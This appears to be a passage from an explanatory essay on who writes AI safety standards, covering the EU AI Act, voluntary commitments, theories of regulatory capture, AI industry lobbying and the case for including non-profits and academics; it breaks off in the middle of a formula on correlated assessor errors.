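# Who sets AI safety standards: companies, governments, and the role of non-profits and academics

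## What AI safety standards are and which groups write them

An AI safety standard is a written statement of what the developer of an AI system must do or show, specific enough that other people can check whether the developer has done it. A requirement to test a model for one named danger, by a set method, and publish the result would qualify, but "test the model before release" is too vague. People also use the term more loosely for anything from a conference resolution to an act of parliament. These documents differ considerably in who writes them and in what happens to a company that ignores them.

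### From norms to laws

A safety norm is a shared expectation about how companies should build, test or release AI, whether or not anyone has written it down. The Asilomar AI Principles, a list that researchers and executives agreed on at a 2017 conference, include several norms, such as that countries should avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. Nobody could audit a company against that principle because it sets no test or threshold. Such norms can still spread, as AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023) shows with the text of a California legislative resolution that reproduced the whole list six years later.

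A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise that no law enforces. Seven American companies made a set of these commitments at the White House in July 2023, and six companies signed another set in September 2026. President Trump called the 2026 accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

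The EU AI Act is a law that relies on both technical standards and a code of practice. Published in July 2024 and amended in 2026, it regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, and general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, according to their capabilities. The detailed rules for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, are to come from harmonised standards. These are European technical standards, and a company that follows them is legally presumed to comply with the law. For general-purpose models, the detail comes from a code of practice that developers may sign to show that they meet their duties.

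A technical standard sets out a procedure or requirement in enough detail for an engineer to follow it and an auditor to check it. Committees at the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write harmonised standards. They published the first one for the AI Act, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, in October 2026. The rest were still in development that month, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service keeps up to date. A company may ignore a harmonised standard, but it must then prove by other means that it meets the law.

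The code of practice gives companies less legal protection than a harmonised standard. Independent experts, many of them academics, drafted it under the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026, and it presents the code as a practical tool comparable to them. But only a harmonised standard brings the presumption of conformity, as the European Parliament briefing points out, so a company that signs the code has a recognised way to argue that it complies but could still be found not to.

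The Act itself binds everyone in its scope, whether or not they have signed anything. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Fines for these practices can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026). The rules for high-risk systems start later, in December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and exam scoring, and in August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety laws already cover.

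| Kind of rule | AI example | Who drafts it | Whom it binds | What follows a breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Norm | Asilomar AI Principles (2017) | Whoever convenes the discussion, if anyone writes it down | Nobody in law | Criticism, loss of reputation |
| Voluntary commitment | White House commitments (2023) | Companies, often with a government | The companies that sign, by their word only | Criticism; no penalty specific to the promise |
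| Technical standard | European standard on quality management for AI providers (2026) | Committees at standards bodies | Companies that choose to follow it | The company loses the presumption that it meets the law |
| Code of practice | EU code for general-purpose models | Independent experts under the European Commission | Developers that sign | The legal duties remain, and the developer must show compliance another way |
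| Law | EU AI Act (2024) | Governments and parliaments | Everyone in its scope | Fines and orders from regulators |

Instruments lower in the table are more binding, but not more detailed. Legislators write general duties, such as managing quality or reducing risk, which mean little until someone decides what counts as enough. In the European system, the drafters of the standards and the code largely decide that, so a seat on a drafting committee can matter as much as a vote in a parliament.

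### The four groups

Companies build AI systems and know the most about them. Only a few can build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Several of those companies publish a safety framework, a policy on which model capabilities they consider dangerous and what they will do when a model reaches them. Governments pass laws and invite written public comments on proposed rules. Some also run AI safety institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which test models and advise on standards. Academics at universities and research institutes supply evidence and sometimes draft the standards.

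Non-profits are the most mixed of the four groups. The term covers any organisation that distributes no profit to owners, and *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's published guest list for its 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, shows some of the range. The list includes the Alignment Research Center, which had tested models for dangerous abilities. This is outside testing, in which people whom a company does not employ examine its models or safety practice. Think tanks on the list, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, study policy and publish proposals, while the Algorithmic Justice League campaigns on behalf of people whom AI systems treat unfairly. Open Philanthropy, also listed, mainly funds others. Consumer and labour bodies, which speak for people as buyers or workers, are poorly represented, and the list includes no trade union. Non-profits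 that speak for affected people or for a cause make up what this field calls civil society.

Academics and civil society groups ask for different things, though they are often listed together, as they were on that guest list. The organisers of the AI Fringe, a series of public events around the summit, afterwards had each sector write its own chapter of a joint paper. The academics focused on skills training, data quality and the carbon footprint of AI. The civil society groups called for an act of Parliament giving regulators power to demand information, and argued that there was strong evidence against relying on voluntary codes to make companies put safety first. A panel of ordinary citizens also wrote a chapter, calling for a system of governance with citizens at its centre.

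These groups overlap. The British government listed Cohere for AI, the research arm of the AI company Cohere, under academia and civil society. It listed the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that large AI developers set up and fund, under industry. Some individuals also belong to more than one group. Francesca Rossi, who represented IBM among the founders of the Partnership on AI, was also a professor on leave from the University of Padova.

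Acting "without a profit motive" means having no owners who gain when an AI product sells and no pay that depends on those sales. Governments mostly meet that description too, though they want economic growth and an edge over rival countries, but the phrase here refers to non-profits and academics. These groups still have other motives. A campaign group has a cause and needs supporters, a think tank needs its next grant, and an academic needs publications and a reputation. These motives lead to different priorities. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014, works to steer technology away from extreme, large-scale risks. More than 100 civil society organisations complained before the Bletchley summit that it focused too much on speculative risks and too little on harm that AI was already doing, according to Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed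 opportunity"* (2023). The institute and these organisations would have written very different standards, though neither stood to earn anything from selling a model.

### Who drafted and who attended, 2016 to 2023

In September 2016, Suleyman (2016) of DeepMind announced in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society* that his laboratory had joined Amazon, Google, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft to form the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that would work out best practices for the field. Company researchers took the first board seats, and the founders promised the rest to people from academia and non-profits (Fortune, 2016). Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, the co-chair, promised a "fiercely independent" organisation (Xconomy, *Tech Giants' Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI*).

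Six not-for-profit directors joined the Partnership on AI's board in 2017, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, which also list Apple as a founding company. The founding companies paid for the early years with multi-year grants, and later funding came from for-profit partners' membership dues and from foundations. According to its funding statement, the Partnership accepts its main corporate funding only as general support, not tied to any programme, so that a funder cannot steer particular work. In the same statement, it says that a coalition of companies, civil society and universities founded it. That is hard to reconcile with the 2016 announcements, when the founders still had to fill the seats for outsiders.

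The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, organised the drafting of the Asilomar AI principles at a conference it hosted in January 2017. About 150 people attended, including Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, according to IIIM, an Icelandic research institute whose director was there. Academic centres from Cambridge and Oxford also sent people, according to CSER (2017), the Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (Future of Life Institute, 2017) describes how the organisers collected views from existing reports, condensed them into a list of principles, and surveyed the participants before the conference. At the conference, small groups revised the list, in several cases leaving competing versions of one principle, and everyone then voted on every version. The 23 principles adopted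 each had the support of at least 90% of those present.

That is a high bar, but it measures agreement among people the organisers picked from academia and industry. The agreement also hid some differences. Dan Weld, a University of Washington computer scientist who signed, told the institute that he accepted the principle against assuming upper limits on future AI but thought the worry behind it was a distraction from job losses and terrorism.

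Governments took the lead on the OECD Principles. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, agreed in May 2018 to form an expert group to scope the principles. Of the 55 members on the OECD's list, 33 represented governments or the European Commission, four represented organised business, two civil society, two trade unions and one the engineers' association IEEE. The other 13 were invited experts. These categories understate the presence of companies and universities, because the invited experts included staff of DeepMind and OpenAI and researchers from MIT and Harvard, and a few of the government seats went to professors, two of them from universities in Tokyo.

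The group sent its proposals to the OECD, which reviewed them and developed the final text, according to *What are the OECD Principles on AI?* (2019) from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which supplied two of the experts. On 22 May 2019, the OECD's 36 member countries and six others, including Brazil and Argentina, adopted the text, which the OECD (2019) described as the first set of intergovernmental policy guidelines on AI.

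The White House commitments of July 2023 came out of talks between the Biden administration and the seven companies that made them: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies undertook to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and to report publicly on their systems' abilities and limits. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) reproduces the White House fact sheet, which gives some idea of whom the administration heard from. President Biden and Vice President Harris met the chief executives of four of the companies in May, and Biden met researchers in June. In July, Harris met consumer, labour and civil rights leaders to discuss risks in general. Officials also consulted 20 foreign governments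 on the commitments, but the fact sheet doesn't mention consulting the consumer, labour and civil rights groups on them.

The companies promised independent testing, but the text did not specify who would audit them or hold them to account, the Associated Press noted in Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow...* (2023). In the same article, James Steyer, who runs the non-profit Common Sense Media, said that many technology companies had a history of not keeping voluntary pledges.

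The guest list for the Bletchley summit in November 2023 included 46 academic and civil society bodies, 40 from industry and related organisations, 27 governments besides the British hosts, and seven international organisations. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) found that half of the industry group had headquarters in the United States. In the Partnership on AI's *UK AI Safety Summit*, Rebecca Finlay, who led the organisation and chaired a session at the summit, praised a "remarkable civil society contingent". Six months later, the organisation's *Meaningful AI Policy Requires Inclusive, Multistakeholder Participation* described her as one of a small number of civil society voices there. Both descriptions can be fair, because about half of the 46 were universities, learned academies or academic institutes. Signatories of an open letter that the Trades Union Congress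 helped to coordinate complained more bluntly that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI.

Not every group that attended the Bletchley summit was party to the agreements it produced. The Bletchley Declaration, the summit's statement on the risks of frontier AI, was an agreement between states, and a minister told the UK Parliament that 28 governments had signed it. On the second day, a smaller meeting discussed testing new models, the agenda item closest to a safety standard. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten AI companies as parties to its statement, but no universities or non-profits.

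## The argument that those who profit should not write the rules alone

The usual case for giving non-profits and academics a part in writing AI safety standards is an argument about incentives. It has four premises:

1. Strict safety standards cost AI developers money or time.
2. Whoever drafts a standard can lower that cost.
3. Regulators depend on developers for information.
4. A third party with no stake in the developers' profits changes the result.

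If all four premises are true, companies and regulators who write standards by themselves will tend to write weaker ones than the public would want, and outsiders could correct this. The conclusion is only that companies should not write the rules alone, so they could still help draft them. It applies most directly to self-regulatory bodies, which an industry funds to write and apply rules for its own members. The standards body that AI companies are planning is one example. The first three premises hold up fairly well, with exceptions, but there is much less evidence for the fourth.

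### When safety costs money and when it pays

Testing a model takes staff and computing power, and a bad result can delay a release while competitors go ahead with theirs. In *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked, or had recently worked, on AI ethics at technology companies. The interviewees described conflicts with product teams over features and launch dates. They had no authority over the products, so they had to persuade the teams. Arguing that a change would keep the company in line with regulation or improve the product tended to help, but these arguments were of little use for ethical concerns unrelated to compliance or quality.

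The two arguments worked because safety is sometimes profitable, which is also the main objection to the first premise. A chatbot that invents facts or insults people loses customers, and a scandal can damage a company's reputation for years. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the technical documents for seven series of AI models, including GPT, Gemini and Claude, for words related to various harms. In documents from 2022 to 2025, they found that developers had paid attention to discrimination and hate speech from the start, and had long considered violent or illegal content, false information and misuse by criminals. They suggest that the law and the market explain much of this. Companies risk fines or suspension if they break the law, and users want a product they can trust and feel comfortable with.

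The same search found very little about deskilling, the loss of abilities people stop practising when AI does the work, or about addiction to AI systems. Chalkidis and Søgaard see no apparent economic reason for developers to tackle these harms, especially if the remedy is to encourage people to use the product less. A keyword search shows what companies wrote about, which may differ from what they fixed, and Chalkidis and Søgaard acknowledge that they rely heavily on their own judgement to explain the results. But the pattern makes sense, because companies have a financial reason to prevent harms that lead to lost sales or legal claims, and much less reason when customers enjoy the thing that harms them or when the harm falls on someone else.

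Liability could make companies pay for a wider range of harms. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that general law, such as the right to sue for damage, can govern AI without new rules written for it. A developer that must compensate everyone it injures has a reason to take care even if nobody has written a standard. This works best when victims can trace their injury to a particular product and the company can afford to pay. It works badly for a catastrophe that would cost more than the company is worth, because the company cannot lose more than it has. Judges also have to decide what counts as reasonable care, and they may consult the industry's own standards, so it could still matter who wrote them.

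### Why a few large gainers beat many small losers

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of how an industry comes to benefit from its own regulation. Stigler (1971) treated regulation as something that industries demand and the political process supplies. Because a government can ban or require things and take or give money, every industry has a reason to want influence over it. He accepted that a government may force regulation on an unwilling industry, but argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Quote of the Day*, 2018). People now say that a regulator has been captured when it comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public, although Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture" (Carrigan and Coglianese, *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*).

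In the classic form of capture, the rules are too strict, and established firms support them because newcomers cannot afford to comply. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises a later, less absolute version by Sam Peltzman, an economist who developed Stigler's theory, in which rules that protect the public on balance can still favour large firms. American drug companies must prove that a new drug is safe and effective, which large companies can afford far more easily than small ones. Similarly, the costs of the banking rules that Congress passed in 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the market. This qualifies the first premise, because a developer may welcome a costly standard if it costs rivals more.

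Stigler's theory also has to explain why the public doesn't outvote an industry when it has far more votes. The economist Mancur Olson had offered an answer in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a weak testing rule saves each of five developers $20 million and costs each of 100 million people $3. The public loses $300 million so that the companies can gain $100 million. But each company has a $20 million reason to hire lobbyists, while nobody will spend a week reading a draft standard to save $3. Each person would also benefit from a stricter rule whether or not they had worked for it, so everyone can leave the work to others. Dickinson applies the same reasoning to AI and expects companies such as Google and Facebook to shape the rules that lawmakers write to constrain them.

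A non-profit is one way around Olson's problem, because a foundation or a few thousand donors can pay a small staff to read the drafts on everyone's behalf. But donors still get little back personally, so there will usually be fewer of these groups, with smaller budgets, than the number of people affected would suggest.

### What would prove capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that Stigler's followers have often found capture too easily. Stigler advised researchers to infer a rule's true purpose from who gained and who lost. But any rule leaves somebody better off, so a search for winners almost always succeeds. An industry may gain from a rule because it captured the regulator, but it may also gain from a sensible rule or a mistaken one.

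Their example of weak evidence is an 1892 letter to a railroad president from Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general. Olney advised against trying to abolish the new Interstate Commerce Commission, which oversaw the railroads, and predicted that it would come to share the railroads' view as it grew older. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railroads captured the commission. The letter is suggestive, but it shows only that one interested person expected capture.

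Carpenter and Moss ask anyone who alleges regulatory capture to do three things. The accuser should give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong. They should show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's. They should also show that the industry intended the shift and that its actions plausibly caused a good part of it. By this test, a developer's praise for a safety standard is not enough to show capture.

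Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off without the rule or with a completely new one, from weak capture, where the rule still does more good than harm but less good than it could. Dickinson cites the danger of capture as one reason to avoid special laws for AI. Carpenter and Moss object to this kind of reasoning when nobody has measured the extent of capture, and the studies in their book mostly found industry influence that was real but limited. If AI standards suffer from weak capture, it makes more sense to change who helps write them than to abandon them.

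### How companies influence AI rules

Most influence on policy happens in private, so researchers have to ask the people who see it. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and researchers, and ten with people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation in the United States and Europe. They did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They showed the experts a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most at the time.

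| Channel | What it involves | Interviews, out of 17 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and remedies policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying in meetings, at dinners and at events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing research, for example through company funding | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding information, or releasing only the helpful parts | 9 |
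| Status | Policymakers' deference to technical expertise or social prestige | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing coverage, for example through sponsored content | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Giving money, or favours such as speaking invitations | 4 |

The answers on agenda-setting support the second premise, that drafters can lower their own costs. Experts worried that companies' own safety frameworks and the 2023 White House commitments had in effect set the starting point for regulation. A former congressional staffer thought that large companies might want their existing practices made law, because they would have to spend little more while their competitors had to catch up. Small changes in wording can also save a company a lot of money. Interviewees said that companies had tried to widen the EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models and to raise the amount of computing power at which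 a model counts as advanced. Two of them independently mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company from requirements in the Act.

On the third premise, the experts complained that developers withheld information that regulators needed. For example, OpenAI had published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, and companies rarely revealed what was in their training data. The former staffer compared arguing with an AI company about technical matters to arguing with the military about statistics that the military produces and knows better. But a regulator can rely on a company's knowledge without being captured. Wei and colleagues stress that regulators need industry's expertise, and they recommend building technical knowledge in government and civil society so that officials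 have other sources of advice.

Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They were more worried about the future, and most feared weak regulation or none at all, the reverse of Stigler's classic case. Only three talked about companies using regulation against competitors. One economist dismissed the idea that rules could keep newcomers out of a business where training a single model costs billions of dollars.

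These counts show how many interviews treated a channel as important, not how often companies used it or whether it worked. The sample was small and not random, and more than half of it came from civil society, which competes with companies for policymakers' attention. The experts named 14 goals for AI regulation but agreed on little beyond preventing harm, which came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. This would make it hard to give the account of the public interest that Carpenter and Moss ask for. The interviews took place before any rules for general-purpose AI were in force in the United States, Britain or the EU, so they describe an early stage. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* describes a newer study in which researchers again found lobbying, donations and former policymakers taking jobs with AI companies. The most common message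 the researchers identified was that regulation stifles innovation.

### Lobbying and election money in 2025 and 2026

Industry already had many more lobbyists than anyone else when the experts gave their interviews. Companies and their associations hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. Industry also accounted for 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held that year.

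Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI Policy* (2026) reports that AI lobbying in the United States has since grown, reaching a record $130 million in 2025, with Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company Alphabet each spending millions. OpenAI and Anthropic then set new highs for their own federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026. These totals show how much the companies care about the rules but not what each company asked for, and AI companies do not all want the same thing.

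Lobbying figures also leave out most of the people companies employ to deal with government. Hall and Sun (2026), in *Investing in Political Expertise*, used the text of more than 100,000 job listings to identify over 250,000 people in policy roles in the United States. They estimate that corporate policy teams are, very roughly, 13 times the size of lobbying teams. Their figures cover all industries, and some of this work is following new rules rather than trying to change them. Even so, few non-profits could match policy teams of that size.

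Election money is a separate channel, and only four of the interviews in 2024 treated it as important. Much of it goes through super PACs, American political committees that can raise unlimited sums to support or oppose candidates. They must disclose their donors and may not give money directly to candidates or coordinate with them, as Hillier explains in *Capitol Hill Climbing*. Three super PACs that favour faster AI development appeared in August and September 2025, according to *AI companies policy advocacy Sep 2025* (2025), a forum post by a critic of the companies. One of them, Leading the Future, involves the OpenAI executives Greg Brockman and Chris Lehane and reportedly had more than $100 million. Meta reportedly put tens of millions into each of the other two. These were announced sums, and the committees may spend less.

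Companies can influence officials just by announcing political spending. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz said it would support candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who did not. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues reported that many elected officials took this as a warning against any regulation of general-purpose AI.

Groups that want stricter rules lobby too. In *You (Probably) Don't Know How Pressure Politics Work*, Hillier names Americans for Responsible Innovation on the safety side and Build American AI on the other, and expects the wording of some bills to follow material from one or the other. Legislators who have no time to write a bill can borrow text from whichever group they already agree with. This gives a small non-profit more influence than its budget would suggest, though its opponents can supply text too.

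The companies have not got everything they wanted. Although the industry had allies in the White House, attempts in Washington to override state AI laws had repeatedly failed by April 2026, as Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026) notes. In Carpenter and Moss's terms, there is good evidence that companies have tried to influence the rules, but weaker evidence that they have moved policy away from the public interest.

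### How a third party could prevent capture

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ayres and Braithwaite worked out in detail how outsiders might stop a regulator from being too lenient with an industry. They called their proposal tripartism and had first published it in the article *Tripartism* (1991). It starts from the observation that regulators often get better results when they cooperate with firms, and that cooperation grows when the same inspector deals with the same firm for years. But long relationships also make it easier for a firm to win the inspector over. Governments can rotate inspectors or bind them with detailed rules, but then they lose the cooperation.

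They illustrated the dilemma with a model of pollution control by the political scientist John Scholz. Each cell of the table gives hypothetical figures for the tons of pollution the firm removes in a year and the cost of removing them.

| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator enforces every rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm cooperates | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

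The regulator and the firm both do better when they cooperate (100 tons for $2 million) than when they fight (75 tons for $3 million). Each can do better still by taking advantage of the other once. If they expect to meet many times, the regulator can keep the firm honest by being flexible while the firm cooperates and strict after it evades.

Capture undermines this threat. Ayres and Braithwaite describe a captured regulator as one who gives some weight, α, to the firm's interests:

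regulator's payoff = α × firm's payoff + (1 − α) × public's payoff

At α = 0 the regulator cares only about the public's payoff, here the removal of pollution, and at α = 1 only about the firm's. As α rises, the regulator eventually prefers to tolerate evasion, and the result is 50 tons for $1 million. But a little sympathy can be useful, because a regulator who cares somewhat about the firm's costs is less likely to impose the $4 million outcome on a firm that is already cooperating. The paper's goal is therefore to prevent the harmful kind of capture without making regulators indifferent to costs.

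Tripartism lets a public interest group see all the information the regulator has, take part in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and sue or prosecute under the law just as the regulator can. In a workplace, for example, an elected union safety representative would accompany the government inspector, receive the report, and could take enforcement action if the inspector did nothing. Most Australian states had recently changed their workplace safety laws in roughly this direction.

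An invented example, not from the book, shows why these powers might matter. Suppose that a lax deal is worth 40 to a firm, and that the regulator loses 50, in reputation or career, if someone exposes it. With no outsider present, the chance of exposure is 20%, so the regulator's expected loss is 0.2 × 50 = 10. A favour worth slightly more than 10, such as the prospect of a good job, would win the regulator over and leave the firm with a gain of almost 30. Now suppose that a public interest group sees the same documents as the regulator and raises the chance of exposure to 90%. The regulator's expected loss rises to 0.9 × 50 = 45, and a favour large enough to offset it would cost the firm more than the 40 it gains from the deal.

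In this case, the favour stops being worthwhile for the firm when the chance of exposure reaches 80%, because the regulator's expected loss then equals the firm's gain. If a group raises the chance only to 60%, the price of the favour rises to 30, but the firm still comes out ahead by 10. Outsiders who attend meetings without seeing the important documents could easily fall short of the 80% needed. Ayres and Braithwaite wrote that tripartism will not work where the weaker party has no power and no information, and they wanted governments to pay for groups to hire technical experts. In AI governance, outside groups have often not even had a place in the talks. No non-profit was a party to the statement on safety testing at the Bletchley summit in 2023.

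The invented case also assumes that capture is a trade of a favour for a lax deal. In the channel that came up most often in the interviews by Wei and colleagues, a company instead persuades officials to think about AI safety in its own terms. There is no secret deal to expose, and the officials may sincerely believe that they are serving the public. An outsider can help here only by giving officials other evidence and questions to consider, for example through the public comments that *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examines.

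*Tripartism* describes its own case as "purely theoretical" and calls for trials to find out where the idea works. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a published reply to the book, argues that the book underestimates the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence, and that its proposals would probably not make regulation serve the general welfare any better. The worked case shows that a third party could prevent capture under certain conditions, but not how often those conditions hold.

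### Who guards the guardians

A firm that can win over a regulator can try to win over a public interest group too. Adding a second group to watch the first doesn't solve the problem, since someone would then have to watch the second. Ayres and Braithwaite argued that a group's position as guardian should instead be open to challenge. They borrowed the idea from economics, where a firm with no competitors may still keep prices low for fear of attracting one. Similarly, a group's leaders will be more careful if members can see what they agreed to and vote them out, or if another group can take their place.

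Challengers also make capture more expensive. Under tripartism, any group with the right to sue can enforce the law, so the firm has to win over all of them as well as the regulator. In the invented case, if the regulator and four groups cost 10 each, the firm would have to spend 50 on a deal worth 40. Some activists will refuse any offer, which wastes whatever the firm spent on the others.

*Tripartism* gives an example from technical standards in which an outside group had some of the influence of a committee member because it might step in. In the early 1980s, when one of the paper's authors worked there, the Australian Federation of Consumer Organisations had the resources to sit on only about 50 standards committees at a time. It sometimes declined a seat "for the time being" and asked to see the drafts and minutes instead. The national standards body told the federation about drafts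 that affected consumers, partly because it would probably have found out anyway and caused political trouble.

This depends on someone being able to step in. The economists who proposed the theory admitted that few real markets work as it describes, and studies of American airline routes, once a favourite example, did not support it. A consumer group can read minutes with a small staff, but checking whether a company tested a frontier model properly takes much scarcer skills and the developer's cooperation. A group that does this checking badly may therefore have no rival to replace it.

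People without a profit motive can overlook the same things companies do. When Chalkidis and Søgaard searched about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025, they found only 10 on cognitive and mental health. Many researchers who publish at these conferences work at universities. Chalkidis and Søgaard attribute the gap partly to companies' influence over academic research, but also to academics' habit of choosing problems that lead to quick publications.

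Other groups have economic interests too. Carpenter and Moss note that a trade union could bend regulation towards its members at the public's expense, and that activists may value safety more highly than the public does. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists groups whose livelihoods AI may threaten, including lawyers, teachers, health-care providers and media companies, as a further problem for any central AI regulator. A professional association, even a non-profit one, might call for a safety standard mainly because it would slow down a competitor.

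Some groups may be too zealous. Scholz compared workplace safety enforcement in 34 American states and found that it was less effective where workers were more involved. Ayres and Braithwaite doubted that workers were the cause, because Scholz had measured their involvement by the number of complaints they filed, and workers complain more when enforcement is poor. But they accepted that conflict can bring members and donations to a campaign group, and that its leaders may prefer a glorious defeat to a quiet agreement.

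In their view, exclusion makes this worse, and the pollution table shows why. A group that can't tell whether the firm is cooperating will always want strict enforcement, which removes more pollution either way (125 tons instead of 100 if the firm is cooperating, 75 instead of 50 if it isn't). Only a group that can see what the firm is doing has a reason to reward cooperation. They also pointed to powerful union federations in Australia and Sweden, which usually preferred practical gains to symbolic fights. Those federations may have been moderate before they became powerful, though, so the example doesn't establish that power made them moderate.

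Even a group that asks for too much can improve the outcome. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the law requires a safety level of 100, the firm argues for 80, and the regulator argues for 100. If they settle on the average, the result is 90. Adding a campaign group that demands 130 brings the average to about 103, which is closer to what the law requires. If the group demanded more than 150, the result would be further from the legal level than it was without the group.

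This defence works only if everyone already knows what the law means. Ayres and Braithwaite designed tripartism for enforcing rules that a legislature had settled, and in their simplest version a single group represents the public. They thought tripartism might also be used to write rules, but that public participation would then have to include more than one group. The people who draft an AI safety standard have no figure of 100 to return to, because they are deciding what the figure should be. If they settle on an average, the result depends on which groups they invited.

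## What outsiders know and whom they represent

Two further arguments for including non-profits and academics would apply even if every AI company sincerely wanted strict standards and no regulator were at risk of capture. First, company staff don't know everything that a good standard depends on, and they tend to make the same mistakes. Second, a standard determines how much risk other people will live with, so those people should have a say in it.

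### Knowledge that developers lack

Developers know how they trained a model, what it can do in tests and how earlier versions failed. But whether it harms anyone also depends on who uses it and on whom. In *Seizing the 'AI moment'*, an article for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Davies and Birtwistle (2023) argued that risk does not simply grow with a system's abilities. An older system can cause unexpected harm in a new setting, particularly if nobody has consulted the people there. They also pointed out that some harms fall mainly on particular groups. Fake pornographic images mostly hurt women, and poor working conditions in the AI supply chain mostly hurt low-income workers in the Global South. Testing a finished model's abilities would not show how the company's contractors treated the people who labelled its data.

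Outsiders might notice some things first. A nurse might see that colleagues on a busy ward approve an AI tool's suggestions without reading them. Patients know what they would never tell a chatbot, and teachers can see which pupils have stopped trying. Security researchers know how attackers behave, and social scientists can find out whether a problem that each of these people thought was a one-off is common.

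Outsiders' knowledge justifies giving them a part in writing standards only if companies can't easily get the same knowledge themselves, which is open to doubt. A company with hundreds of millions of users has records of how people use its product that no union or university can match, and it can hire nurses and sociologists. Its records are less helpful when the person harmed is not a user, such as a job applicant rejected by somebody else's software. The company also decides which of its findings to release.

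The outsiders who take part must also have the relevant knowledge. A policy researcher in London may know no more about a hospital ward than an engineer in San Francisco. Davies and Birtwistle said consumer groups, trade unions and organisations representing marginalised groups should bring in the views of affected people. Few such organisations attended the Bletchley summit two months later.

People who know where a system does harm may still not know what to require of its developer. The nurse can report that nobody reads the suggestions, but someone else may have to work out whether a warning, a delay or a staffing rule would help. Some of the dangers that worry frontier developers most, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, have no victims yet to describe them. Biologists and security specialists outside the companies can help with these dangers, but teachers and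 patients have little to add. The case for consulting a wide range of people is therefore strongest for harms that are already happening.

### Why similar people make similar mistakes

People who trained in the same field, read the same papers and move between the same few employers may overlook the same danger. The companies' safety frameworks provide some evidence of this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and concentrated on dangers the developers had already listed, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

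The frameworks had different gaps, however. The best one scored 34%, but a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. Companies could therefore fix some of their omissions by copying each other, without outside help. The scores also depend on the criteria, which came from an earlier proposal that Siméon Campos, one of the study's authors, wrote with others. A company that disagreed with his view of risk management would score badly even if it was right. A framework also records only what a company has promised, and its staff may do more in practice.

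An invented example shows how much shared mistakes can matter. Suppose that ten company assessors each rate how dangerous a model is on a numerical scale, and the company takes the average. Each assessor's errors average out to zero over many models and have a variance of 1. (Variance here is the average of the squared errors, so a lower figure is better.) If the ten made unrelated mistakes, their average would have a variance of only 0.1. But suppose that the correlation between any two assessors' errors is 0.6, so that when one rates a model too low, the others tend to as well. For *n* assessors with a correlation of ρ:

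variance of the average = 1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*) × ρ

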